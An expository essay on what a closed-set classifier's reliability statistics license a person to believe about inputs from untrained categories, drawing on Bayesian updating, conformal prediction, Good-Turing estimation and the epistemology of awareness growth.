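# Whether a classifier's reliability statistics license belief about inputs outside its trained categories

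## What is a classifier's reliability, and what is it to update on its report?

A classifier is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns one label from a list. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that sort X-ray images into healthy and diseased. Before anyone relies on a classifier, its makers usually test it on examples whose correct labels they already know, and publish how often it was right and wrong. Those figures are its reliability statistics, and they cover the categories in the test. If someone later gives the program an input from another category, it will usually still return one of its labels. What the published figures permit anyone to believe about that input is a question of probability, of how trained programs behave, and of epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief.

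Suppose a classifier has two labels, "cat" and "dog". Its makers test it on 1,000 photographs of cats and 1,000 of dogs, and it labels 950 of each correctly. Someone then shows it a photograph of a fox, and it returns "dog". It could not have returned "fox" or "neither", because it is a closed-set classifier, which must return one of a fixed list of labels. The label it returns is its report.

### Training, testing and accuracy

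The makers gather photographs of cats and dogs, label each one correctly, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. This is called training, and the photographs are the training set. Nobody writes out rules for telling a cat from a dog. The program is now usually a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers.

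Agreement with the training set proves little, since a flexible enough program can fit those examples and still do badly on new ones. Grote, Genin and Sullivan give the extreme case in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, where a deep neural network trained on white noise fits the noise very well and then fails on future samples. So the makers hold back some labelled examples, the test set, and use them only to measure the finished program. If they adjust the program after seeing the test results and test it again on the same photographs, the score will tend to make the program look better than it is.

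The test estimates the classifier's accuracy. Statisticians treat every example as drawn from one probability distribution, which fixes how often each kind of photograph appears with each label. Grote and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that a fresh example from that distribution gets the right label. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but the success rate on the test set, here 1,900 out of 2,000 or 95 per cent, is a good estimate of it when the test set is large. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, the chance that the success rate on 2,000 photographs differs from the true accuracy by five percentage points or more is below one in ten thousand.

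That guarantee holds only if the future examples come from the same source as the test examples. Grote and colleagues point out that the theory provides no guarantees for a program working on examples from another source. A bigger test set does not help, because testing on a million more cats and dogs would almost certainly pin down the accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point but provide no information about foxes.

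A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the program makes. If the test set had held 1,900 dogs and 100 cats, a program that labelled every photograph "dog" would also have scored 95 per cent. Careful makers therefore publish a confusion table, often called a confusion matrix, which shows how often the program gave each label to inputs from each true category. IEEE's *Confusion matrices* describes a layout in which the rows are the true categories and the columns are the labels.

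| True category | Label returned: "cat" | Label returned: "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 950 | 50 |
| Dog | 50 | 950 |

There are two rows, and a fox belongs in neither.

### Confidence and calibration

Most networks return a number along with the label. The network gives each label a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. If the network gives "cat" a logit of 1 and "dog" a logit of 3 for a photograph, softmax yields about 0.12 and 0.88. The network returns the label with the largest number, and *Neural Clamping* (2022), like most of the literature, calls that number the prediction's confidence.

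These numbers look like probabilities, but whether they can be read that way has to be tested. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives the usual standard, which is that a classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, for example, about 80 should be right. To measure how far a classifier falls short, researchers sort its test answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The result is the expected calibration error. Suppose the cat-dog classifier had an average confidence of 0.99 on 1,600 of its test photographs and got 98 per cent of them right, while on the other 400 its average confidence was 0.85 and it got 83 per cent right. The gaps are 0.01 and 0.02, so the expected calibration error is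 0.012, which is small.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some modern families of network are both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs. But a well-calibrated program can still be useless. On a test set of half cats and half dogs, a program that ignored the photograph and attached a confidence of 0.5 to every answer would be perfectly calibrated. Calibration, like accuracy, also depends on both the program and the cases it is tested on. Softmax divides a total confidence of one between "cat" and "dog" whatever the photograph shows, even if it shows a fox.

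### New categories and new appearances

Researchers call an input in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) observe that most machine-learning models rely on a closed-world assumption that every input they receive in use will be in-distribution. In their example, this assumption fails when a user uploads a selfie to a food classifier.

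The selfie is a case of semantic shift, in which inputs come from categories that have no training examples and no label of their own. In covariate shift, the categories stay the same but their appearance changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, treat the two as separate axes, and an input can lie far along either or both. A dog at night is a covariate shift for the cat-dog classifier. A fox photographed in the same conditions as the training images is a semantic shift, and a fox at night is both. Wang and colleagues complain that the standard large-scale tests mixed the two up. When researchers tested whether a network trained on ImageNet could flag pictures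 from Places, another image collection, the pictures differed from the training data in both category and appearance, so a good score did not show which difference the method had detected.

The meaning of "semantic shift" is not quite settled. In the 2025 paper on safety assurance, it covers changes over time in how labels are distributed. An animal shelter that begins to take in nine dogs for every cat has undergone a semantic shift by that definition, although every animal there still fits one of the classifier's labels. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves the term for the appearance of classes absent from training and calls a change in proportions label shift. The fox fits this narrower sense.

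The difference affects what a test could show. Covariate shift can do great damage, but the inputs still have correct labels. Grote and colleagues retell a well-known case in which a classifier for wolves and huskies had learned to treat snow in the background as a sign of a wolf, so it was likely to mislabel a husky in the snow. Somebody could photograph huskies in snow and wolves on grass, run the test again and fill in a new confusion table with the same rows and columns. Somebody could also add a row for foxes and count how often the classifier returned each label, but none of those labels would be correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model should not make any prediction for such inputs.

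### Credence and Bayes' rule

The person looking at the report "dog" has opinions of her own, and the question is how the report should change them. Philosophers call a degree of belief between 0 and 1 a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the two rules that most followers of the Bayesian approach accept. First, she lists possibilities of which exactly one must be true, and her credences in them sum to 1. Second, when she learns something, she drops to zero every possibility that the new evidence excludes and scales up the rest by a common factor, so that if she thought one survivor twice as likely as another before, she still does. This is updating. (A list with only "cat" and "dog" on it breaks the first rule as soon as foxes are about.)

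Evidence often rules out none of the possibilities she cares about. The classifier makes mistakes, so it may report "dog" when the animal is a cat. She then needs the likelihood of each hypothesis, which is the probability of the report if that hypothesis is true. People easily confuse this with the probability of the hypothesis given the report, and the two can differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with American mortality figures for 2000. That year, 57 per cent of the people who died were 75 or older, but only about 8 per cent of people aged 75 or older died.

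Bayes' rule leads from the first kind of number to the second. For a hypothesis H and a report R,

P(H | R) = P(H) × P(R | H) / P(R)

The upright bar means "given". Her new credence in the hypothesis is her old credence multiplied by the likelihood, then divided by the overall probability of the report. To calculate that probability, she multiplies her old credence in each possibility on her list by its likelihood and adds up the results.

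The confusion table supplies likelihoods. The probability of the report "dog" is 0.95 if the animal is a dog (bottom row) and 0.05 if it is a cat (top row). Someone who is sure that the animal is one or the other, and thinks each equally likely, therefore raises their credence that it is a dog from 0.5 to 0.95 when the classifier reports "dog". Doctors do the same calculation with a diagnostic test, whose sensitivity (how often it is positive for the sick) and specificity (how often it is negative for the healthy) are also likelihoods. The table cannot supply the old credence, or prior. A worker at a shelter with nine dogs to every cat should have a higher prior for a dog than the owner of a cattery, and Bayesians disagree about what makes a prior good, beyond consistency.

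### Raising a credence, believing, acting

A person might respond to the report by raising her credence that the animal is a dog from 0.5 to 0.95. She might also simply believe that it is a dog. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, notes that philosophers often call this outright belief, to distinguish it from a degree of belief. On one popular view, the Lockean thesis, a person ought to believe something exactly when she has a rational high credence in it.

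The Lockean thesis faces well-known difficulties. Jackson's *The relationship between belief and credence* reviews several, including a case from Lara Buchak in which someone steals your phone from a room where only Jake and Barbara were sitting. You know nothing about either of them, except that, in this hypothetical, men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake did it should be about 0.91, but many philosophers deny that you should believe he did it, because you have no evidence about Jake in particular. Lotteries raise a similar problem. If one of 100 tickets will win, your credence that any given ticket will lose should be 0.99, yet if you believe of each ticket that it will lose, you seem committed to believing that no ticket will win. Some defenders of the thesis reply that a person can rationally believe each of two things without being rational in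 believing both together.

The report "dog" differs somewhat from the statistic about phone thieves because the photograph itself produced the report. But the 95 per cent figure that gives the report its weight describes a thousand other dogs, and somebody could accept the credence it supports without believing that this photograph shows a dog.

Acting on the report is different again, because it depends on what is at stake. Bayesians often link credence to betting. If a person's credence that the animal is a dog is 0.95, she may reasonably pay up to $95 for a bet that returns $100 if it is. The shelter worker with the same credence might put the animal in a kennel overnight but refuse to give it a flea treatment that is safe for dogs and poisonous to cats. She can do either without deciding what the animal is. She also has sources other than the classifier. Grote and colleagues stress that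 the people who use predictions are usually experts with other evidence, and that a prediction is one ingredient in their decision.

Epistemologists disagree about what a report needs in order to support a belief. Some hold that reliability is enough. Alvin Goldman proposed the best-known version of this view, process reliabilism, in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) summarises it as the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Others hold that the report must also have content, meaning that it must represent something as being so, and be true or false depending on whether it is so.

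## What do reliability figures say about an input that fits none of the trained categories?

The credence of 0.95 in "dog" after the report "dog" depends on treating cat and dog as the only possibilities. Suppose the person using the classifier adds a third, "unseen category", for foxes, badgers and any other animal the classifier has no label for, and gives it a prior credence of e. She divides the remaining 1 − e equally between cat and dog.

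Bayes' rule now needs a third likelihood, the probability that the classifier reports "dog" when the animal belongs to an unseen category. Call this q. It is 1 for a classifier that labels every such animal "dog" and 0 for one that labels them all "cat". The likelihoods for dogs and cats are still 0.95 and 0.05, so

P(dog | "dog") = 0.95 × (1 − e)/2 ÷ [0.95 × (1 − e)/2 + 0.05 × (1 − e)/2 + e × q]

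If e is 0.1, dog and cat each have a prior of 0.45, and the formula becomes

P(dog | "dog") = 0.4275 / (0.45 + 0.1q)

This is 0.95 when q is 0 and 0.78 when q is 1. The table gives her credence in "dog" after the report for some other values of q.

| Prior for "unseen category" | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| e = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| e = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

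In the bottom right-hand corner, she should think the animal is about twice as likely to be something unfamiliar (0.67) as a dog (0.32), even though the same confusion table applies throughout. The q = 0 column stays at 0.95 because the classifier there calls every unfamiliar animal "cat", so an animal it reports as "dog" is never unfamiliar.

The report "dog" can also raise or lower her credence that the animal is unfamiliar. If q is 0.5, that credence doesn't change, because the classifier also reports "dog" for half of the familiar animals (95 per cent of the dogs and 5 per cent of the cats). If q is 1 and e is 0.1, the report raises it from 0.1 to 0.18. The break-even value of q depends on the mix of familiar animals. At a shelter with nine dogs to every cat, the classifier reports "dog" for 86 per cent of the familiar animals, so q would have to exceed 0.86 before the report made an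 unfamiliar animal more likely.

The odds of dog over cat are 19 to 1 whatever e and q are, because the factor (1 − e)/2 multiplies both the 0.95 and the 0.05 and so cancels. Even in the bottom right-hand corner, 0.317 is about 19 times 0.017.

So the figures license a conditional belief. If the animal is a cat or a dog, photographed in the way the test animals were, then the report "dog" multiplies the odds of dog over cat by 19. Someone who started with even odds should then have a credence of 0.95 in "dog", on the condition that it is one or the other. To get an unconditional credence, she multiplies this by her credence, after the report, that the condition holds. With e at 0.1 and q at 1, that is 0.95 × 0.82, or 0.78. If she can see that the animal is a fox, she multiplies by zero, and the conditional belief is still correct but of no use to her.

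### Why the test cannot supply e or q

Estimating q requires counting how often the classifier labels unfamiliar animals "dog", and the test contained no unfamiliar animals. Two classifiers that gave the same labels to all 2,000 test photographs could still label every fox differently. The test cannot be used to estimate e either. The makers chose to include no foxes and equal numbers of cats and dogs, and neither choice is evidence about what people will photograph later.

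The probability of getting this confusion table is the same for every value of e and q, so the table gives a Bayesian no reason to change her opinion of either. The exception is if she already believes that accurate classifiers rely on muzzle shape and so label foxes as dogs. A high score is then evidence about q, but only because of that belief, for which she needs separate grounds.

A catch-all label would not remove the difficulty. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, uses the example of a program that sorts pictures from an underwater camera into "seabass" and "not seabass". Every fish that swims past has a correct label, even if it belongs to a species nobody expected. Likewise, the fox would have a correct label if the classifier's labels were "dog" and "not dog". But if all the "not dog" photographs in the test were cats, the test would measure how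 often the classifier mistakes cats for dogs, not how often it mistakes foxes for dogs.

People who build models that allow for inputs outside the known categories therefore have to get both numbers from elsewhere. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, study systems that match an input, such as a face, to a gallery of known identities. They assign a prior, β, to the possibility that the person is outside the gallery, which is the same quantity as e. The system represents each face as a point on a many-dimensional sphere, and in place of q they assume that people outside the gallery are spread evenly over its surface. That assumption may be sensible, but it could not have come from a test confined to people in the gallery.

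### Hoeffding's bound

The theorem behind the makers' 95 per cent, Hoeffding's inequality, comes down to one formula. If the classifier's accuracy is a, the probability that its success rate on n independent draws will miss a by t or more is at most

2 × exp(−2nt²)

where exp raises the constant 2.718 to the power in brackets. For 2,000 images, this comes to 0.05 when t is about 0.03. A test of that size therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of landing within about three percentage points of the true accuracy, whatever the true accuracy is. Each row of the confusion table has only 1,000 images behind it, and the margin for a single row is about 4.3 points. The ratio of 19 is shakier than the figures it comes from. If the true rates were 0.93 and 0.07 instead of 0.95 and 0.05, it would be about 13.

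For foxes, n is zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of 2 × exp(0) = 2 on the chance of any given error. Probabilities are never greater than 1, so this bound excludes nothing.

The draws for cats and dogs do not stand in for the missing ones either, because the bound covers only the distribution they came from. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008), reviewing *Reliable Reasoning*, a book on induction by Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni, give an example in which the distribution changes but the categories stay the same. Someone might accurately predict lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes until the government introduces a laundry policy. The policy changes the distribution that the predictor's data came from, so a bound on its errors under the old distribution no longer applies.

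Even for cats and dogs, the theorem alone does not justify a belief about the classifier's accuracy. Grote and colleagues point out that such a guarantee holds only before anyone draws the sample. Afterwards the makers have one particular set of photographs, which may be unrepresentative. Sterkenburg similarly notes that, for all such guarantees, a high probability that a test result will be close to the truth does not entail that the truth is probably close to the result obtained. He mentions two ways to argue from the result to the accuracy, which go back to the statisticians R. A. Fisher and Jerzy Neyman. On Fisher's approach, one argues that either the accuracy is near 95 per cent or something improbable has happened. On Neyman's, one argues that a person who always acts on such results will seldom go wrong. Neither argument can be applied to foxes, because both require a sample and there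 is no sample of foxes.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels for each new input instead of a single label, and guarantees that the set will contain the true label with at least a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent.

In a simple version, the makers set aside 99 labelled photographs that were not used in training. They give each one a strangeness score, for example one minus the softmax value for its true label, so a photograph of a dog that the network rates 0.97 for "dog" scores 0.03. When a new photograph arrives, the program calculates, for each possible label, the score the photograph would have if that label were right. It discards the label if that score is among the ten highest of the hundred (the 99 old scores and the new one), and keeps it otherwise.

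The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the cases carries no information. If it holds, the score for the new photograph's true label is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred. It therefore has a 10 per cent chance of being in the top ten, and the program keeps the true label the other 90 per cent of the time. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one source, and that the argument does not depend on how the classifier works. A bad classifier would get the same guarantee, though its sets would usually be larger.

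Suppose the network gives the fox a confidence of 0.97 for "dog". The program will probably return a set containing only "dog", as it would for a typical dog. Its sets can never contain the true label for a fox, because "fox" is not on its list. If the network had split its confidence evenly between the two labels, the program might have discarded both and returned an empty set. A user could take that as a warning, but an odd-looking dog might produce the same result.

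A classifier's prediction sets can have a high coverage figure overall even if they never contain the true label for inputs outside the trained categories, because the guarantee is an average over all inputs. If a classifier trained only on cats and dogs produces sets that contain the true label for 90 per cent of cat and dog photographs, and one photograph in ten shows another animal, the sets contain the true label for 81 per cent of all photographs.

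Xie and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They show that when new categories keep turning up in a population, coverage (the proportion of sets that contain the true label) can fall short of its target by as much as the probability that the next case belongs to a new category. In one of their examples, that probability is still one half after 100 observations, so coverage is at most 50 per cent against a target of 90. Their data are exchangeable throughout, so the shortfall comes entirely from treating the categories seen so far as a complete list. As a remedy, they let the program add a "joker" to the set, a symbol that stands for every label not yet seen. To decide when to add it, the program has to test whether a case belongs to a new category, and that test also relies on exchangeability.

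### When the new inputs come from another source

Recent work has also examined how much of the conformal guarantee remains when exchangeability fails. The failure is usually measured by the total variation distance between the old source and the new one, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never produce the same thing. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for a rule that decides when to stop a long computation, that a guarantee of 1 − α drops to 1 − α − ρ if the distance is at most ρ.

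The same subtraction applies to the cats and dogs. Suppose the old source yields only cats and dogs, while the new one yields the same mixture except that foxes make up a fraction e of its output. The total variation distance between the two sources is then e. If e is 0.1, a 90 per cent guarantee falls to 80 per cent, just below the 81 per cent above. For a source of foxes alone, the distance is 1 and the guarantee is minus 10 per cent. To use the bound, the user needs a value for e, which she could not get from the closed test.

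A bound of this kind describes the worst case, and real results can be better. *C-GRPO* (2026) reports a test of a small language model trained and calibrated on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with a coverage target of 88 per cent. The experimenters then gave it increasingly dissimilar questions, and coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum even on the last set, the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond. They could measure this because every question had a known correct answer. The changes brought by COVID-19 did far more damage on some prediction tasks, which *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as catastrophic. On those tasks the distribution of scores had moved by between 0.68 and 0.96, on a scale where 1 means that the old and new scores no longer overlap.

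Methods for repairing the guarantee mostly assume that the categories have stayed the same. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes the standard repair for covariate shift. The user weights each old example by how much more common inputs like it are in the new source, and if she knows these ratios exactly, the guarantee holds again. If a classifier moved from day to night, she would give extra weight to the few dark photographs she already had. But she has no fox photographs to weight, and the ratio for them would have a denominator of zero. The method also assumes that any given input has the same probability of each label as before, which is false if a photograph that would once have shown a dog may now show a fox.

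In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) study unlabelled new data. They use the classifier's own labels in place of the missing ones and derive minimum levels of coverage, assuming that each category's appearance has changed only by a limited amount. In experiments on standard image collections, the method recovered some of the lost coverage by returning larger sets. But the cat-dog program can only label a fox "cat" or "dog", and the largest set it can return contains only those two labels.

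### Reliable induction and its sampling assumption

Philosophers have long asked what could justify induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Harman and Kulkarni's 2007 book takes its answer from the theory behind test figures. In their *Precis of “Reliable Reasoning”* (2009), they consider the view that people justify their methods by adjusting methods and beliefs until the two fit together, and object that the results are fragile and unreliable. They think justifying a method has to involve assessing its reliability, meaning the statistical likelihood that its conclusions are correct.

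In statistical learning theory, one way to train a classifier is to choose, from a set of classification rules, the rule that makes the fewest errors on the data. The mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that this works when the set is not too flexible. There must be a largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way, which is called the VC dimension of the set. If there is, one can calculate in advance how many examples will bring the chosen rule close to the best in the set, with as high a probability as one likes. The calculation holds for any probability distribution.

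"Any distribution" here means any single distribution shared by the data and the new cases, so this is a weaker reply to sceptics than it sounds, even though it requires no knowledge of what the world is like. The statistician Glenn Shafer, in his *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009), doubts that this assumption, or even exchangeability, is reasonable in many applications. He notes that people in machine learning routinely shuffle the data sets they use to compare methods, because the data in their original order generally fail tests of exchangeability. He also recalls that Jacob Bernoulli wrote to Leibniz in 1703 about using past deaths to find the probabilities of future ones. Leibniz objected that "new diseases attack mankind", each of them an unseen category, and that no number of observed deaths sets limits on what may happen later.

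Shafer thinks prediction can succeed without exchangeability if the relation between an input's features and its label stays fairly stable. That would explain why a dog-breed classifier might cope when familiar breeds appear in new proportions. Shafer's condition is less likely to hold with foxes, because once they are among the inputs, pointed ears and a narrow muzzle can indicate a fox rather than one of the trained breeds.

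In their *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson* (2009), Harman and Kulkarni say that they never meant the theory to cover all induction. They add that the assumption suits some real tasks, such as reading handwritten zip codes, and that the theory works well enough if conditions change slowly enough. The top row of the table above partly supports them. When only one animal in a hundred is unfamiliar, someone who ignores the possibility sets her credence in "dog" at most 0.02 too high. But zip codes are an unusually favourable example, because the postal service decides that every character will be one of ten digits. And even if foxes are rare, their rarity doesn't make the classifier's answer correct when the photograph shows one.

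Michael Strevens raises a different worry in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009). He reads this kind of theory as justifying methods but not the particular beliefs they produce. A passenger boarding an aircraft would learn that its engineers had used a method that eventually leads to the truth, but she wants to know whether this aircraft is safe. Harman and Kulkarni answer that the data and the features of a new case together support the classification that the rule recommends. As stated, this answer also covers the fox, so the training photographs and the fox's features would together support "dog". To avoid this, Harman and Kulkarni would have to restrict the claim to new cases that come from the same source as the data, and whether the fox does is the point at issue.

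Kim and Kang (2026) argue in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* that no finite record of observations entails that the data are independent draws from one distribution, so anyone who derives a guarantee from that assumption has to add it to the record. When the aim is to learn the true probabilities, they call the derivation circular. They are right that the assumption goes beyond the record, but "circular" seems too strong for Hoeffding's bound. The classifier's makers assume that it has some fixed accuracy and that their photographs sample it, but they found the 95 per cent figure by counting.

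Sterkenburg observes that the sampling assumption already works as a kind of "uniformity of nature" assumption. David Hume thought all induction relied on that principle and that nobody could justify it without circularity. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) reports a reply from the philosopher Elliott Sober: even if every induction needs some assumption, they need not all rely on the same one. Each may rest on its own local, empirical claim. For the cat-dog classifier, the claim is that this photograph came from the same sort of source as the test photographs, and people can have evidence about that. A worker at a shelter that accepts only cats and dogs has good evidence for it, while someone sorting pictures from a camera in a wood has good evidence against it, however well the classifier did in its test.

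## How much belief should go to a category not yet seen?

The closed test supplied no value for e, but we can learn about e by sampling the source of the classifier's future inputs. Suppose the makers, instead of choosing cats and dogs, hang a camera in a wood, and a zoologist names the animal in each of the first 200 photographs. Most show one of a few common species, but six species appear exactly once. The makers train a classifier on these photographs. What is the chance that the next photograph shows a species not among them?

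Estimating a category's probability from its share of past cases gives every unseen category a probability of zero. In *None of the above*, a study of how people detect new categories, Navarro and Kemp (2017) point out that anyone who started from these probabilities could never conclude that something belonged to a new category.

The statistician I. J. Good published a better estimate in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations, which here gives 6/200, or 0.03.

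To see why this works, suppose that the last of 201 photographs is still face down. The animal in it is new exactly when its species appears in none of the other 200. If the photographs are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be last, so the chance that the last animal is new is the expected number of species that appear exactly once among the 201, divided by 201. Nobody has seen the last photograph, so the estimate uses the first 200 instead. For independent draws from one stable source, this makes the estimate slightly too high on average, by less than 0.002 for a sample of this size. Chance can cause a larger error, since another 200 photographs from the same wood could easily have included three or nine species seen only once.

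The estimate can be made without knowing how many species live in the wood or how common each one is, but the photographs must be a sample from the wood. For the 2,000 test photographs of cats and dogs, the estimate is zero because neither species appears exactly once. That zero is worthless, since the test set's makers chose what to include.

Someone who puts the cat-dog classifier in the wood can estimate most of e by counting. If 40 of the 200 photographs show neither a cat nor a dog, e is about 0.2. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 0.03 of this belongs to species that even the zoologist has not yet recorded.

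### The Chinese restaurant process

A Bayesian needs a probability for a new kind before there are any photographs to count, and a rule for changing it as they arrive. One popular rule takes its name from a story about a Chinese restaurant with endless tables. Each customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table, which has a fixed weight a. Customers stand for objects and tables for categories. After n objects, n_k of them in category k,

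P(next object is in category k) = n_k / (n + a)

P(next object is in a new category) = a / (n + a)

If a is 2, the chance of a new category is 1 for the first object, 0.2 after 8 objects, 0.04 after 48 and 0.01 after 198. The constant a works like a count of imaginary past sightings of something new. The psychologist John Anderson used a value of about 2.3 in his 1991 model of how people form categories, which makes the chance of a new category 0.011 after 200 objects.

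That chance would be the same whether the 200 photographs had all shown one species or 200 different ones. The Good-Turing estimate would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Both estimates are too extreme, but the variety of past discoveries should surely affect the estimate.

A generalised version takes it into account. Each time a new category appears, part of the weight of that observation, a discount d between 0 and 1, goes to the prospect of further new categories instead of to the category just found. If the n objects fall into K categories, the probability of a new one is

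(a + K × d) / (n + a)

If a is 1, d is 0.5 and someone has seen ten animals, the probability that the next belongs to a new species is 0.18 if the ten came from two species and 0.45 if they came from eight. If d is zero, which restores the original process, the probability is 0.09 in both cases. Navarro and Kemp take the general formula from the philosopher and mathematician Sandy Zabell, who derived it from three assumptions: the learner does not rule out any sequence of categories in advance, the probability of an old category depends only on its own count and n, and the probability of a new one depends only on K and n.

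### What people expect

Navarro and Kemp compared six models with people's judgements. Three of the models fix a and d, either of which may be zero. In the other three, the learner starts unsure of one or both constants, updates on the frequencies observed so far, and averages over the values that remain plausible.

In their first experiment, 200 online participants saw lists of insects caught in traps around the world and judged how likely the next insect was to belong to a new species. The species had arbitrary codes such as "GX12", so participants could rely only on the frequencies. The 29 lists covered every way of dividing up to six insects among species. The analysis used the 158 participants whose answers agreed closely, because most of the others seemed to have answered at random or read the scale backwards. Including everyone barely changed the averages. On average, adding an insect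 from a familiar species lowered the judged probability of a new species by about 9 percentage points, while adding one from a new species raised it by 7.5. The original Chinese restaurant process cannot produce that rise, because n grows with every insect, whatever its species.

In the second experiment, each list had twelve insects. People thought a new species more likely when one species dominated the list and the others were rare than when all the species were equally common. Moving one insect from a common species to a rarer one lowered their answers by about 0.9 points. This makes sense if a lopsided sample suggests that the source has many rare species not yet seen. Under one of the models that learns d, the chance of a new species is 23 per cent after six species seen twice each, and 36 per cent after one species seen seven times and five seen once. Only the two models that learn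 d showed all three effects.

The Good-Turing estimates for the same two lists are 0 and 42 per cent. One of the rules of thumb Navarro and Kemp tested was the proportion of insects that belong to rare species, which is the Good-Turing estimate if "rare" means seen once. It doesn't match people's answers. The proportion is 1 both for a trap with one insect and for a trap with six insects of six species, but people thought a new species was more likely in the second case. The estimate is also of little use when there is only one observation.

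Two further experiments, with about 400 participants each, added pictures. People saw objects with made-up names and then had to put another object in one of the named categories or call it new. They called it new 71 per cent of the time when it looked very different from the nearest example, and 47 per cent when it looked more similar. Adding examples to a category that looked nothing like the test object still made people less inclined to call the object new, although hardly anyone put it in that category. The effect remained when the experimenters hid all but one of the pictures, so that people knew only the names and numbers of the other examples.

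These experiments show how people judge novelty, and Navarro and Kemp don't strongly claim that any of the models is the correct standard. They also describe cases where the models would mislead. If someone expects only a few categories in total, each discovery leaves fewer to find and should make another less likely. Sometimes a person knows that her list is complete. For example, if a station is missing from a line's timetable, she concludes that the train doesn't stop there. Similarly, the worker at a shelter that accepts only cats and dogs doesn't need a formula that always reserves some probability for a third kind of animal.

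### What a rate of novelty leaves open

An estimate of 0.03 applies to the next photograph whatever it shows. To decide whether a particular photograph shows a new species, someone has to look at it and estimate how probable its features would be if the species were new. For their experiments with pictures, Navarro and Kemp assumed that a new category could produce any appearance within the displayed range with roughly equal probability. Erlygin and colleagues made a similar assumption when they modeled unknown faces as spread evenly over a sphere. This may be reasonable for shapes on a screen, but it is less reasonable for animals, because a new species of mammal will probably look like other mammals.

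The rate also doesn't indicate which new species will appear. The six species seen once might be a badger, an otter and four kinds of bat, but the 0.03 applies to all unrecorded species combined, and the formula doesn't divide it between, say, foxes and wallabies.

The rate also contains no information about q, the chance that a given classifier calls an unfamiliar animal "dog". Counting species in the wood won't provide q, but running the classifier on the zoologist's photographs of foxes would give an estimate of q for foxes.

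### The catch-all hypothesis

All these calculations include "something new" as a possibility. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis, and the "unseen category" with prior e was one. Because it covers everything the other hypotheses leave out, her credences can sum to 1 even if she has not thought of every animal. If she has a credence of 0.32 in cat, 0.48 in dog and 0.2 in something else, and then thinks of foxes, she can move part of the 0.2 to "fox" without changing her credences in cat and dog.

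Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* lists several philosophers and economists who use catch-alls or similar placeholders. Patrick Maher, for example, gives a non-zero probability to each scientific theory that nobody has yet formulated. Updating on evidence is then difficult, because the person needs the likelihood of that evidence under "something else". For the report "dog", that likelihood is again q, averaged over animals she hasn't thought of.

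Many philosophers consider catch-alls defective and conclude that orthodox Bayesianism cannot handle new possibilities. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that this reasoning fails. In her view, becoming aware of a possibility means gaining the ability to draw finer distinctions, so someone who thinks of foxes separates possibilities they had lumped together. Her account is a natural description of what happens to the 0.2, but it doesn't supply the missing likelihood.

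### Reverse Bayesianism

Someone may also have no catch-all. Suppose she is sure that the animal is a cat or a dog, with credences of 0.4 and 0.6, until it occurs to her that it might be a fox. Bayes' rule cannot give her new credences, because it multiplies a prior for each hypothesis and she had no prior for "fox". Pettigrew observes that epistemologists have a well-developed account of how credences should respond to new evidence, but no satisfactory one for cases like this, which they call awareness growth.

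The economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed in *Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who adds a new category should keep the ratios between her old credences, and several philosophers have adopted the same rule. If she gave cat 0.4 and dog 0.6, and now gives fox 0.2, she splits the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio, so cat falls to 0.32 and dog to 0.48. The name fits because this step reverses an ordinary update. If she later learned that the animal was not a fox, Bayes' rule would return her credences to 0.4 and 0.6.

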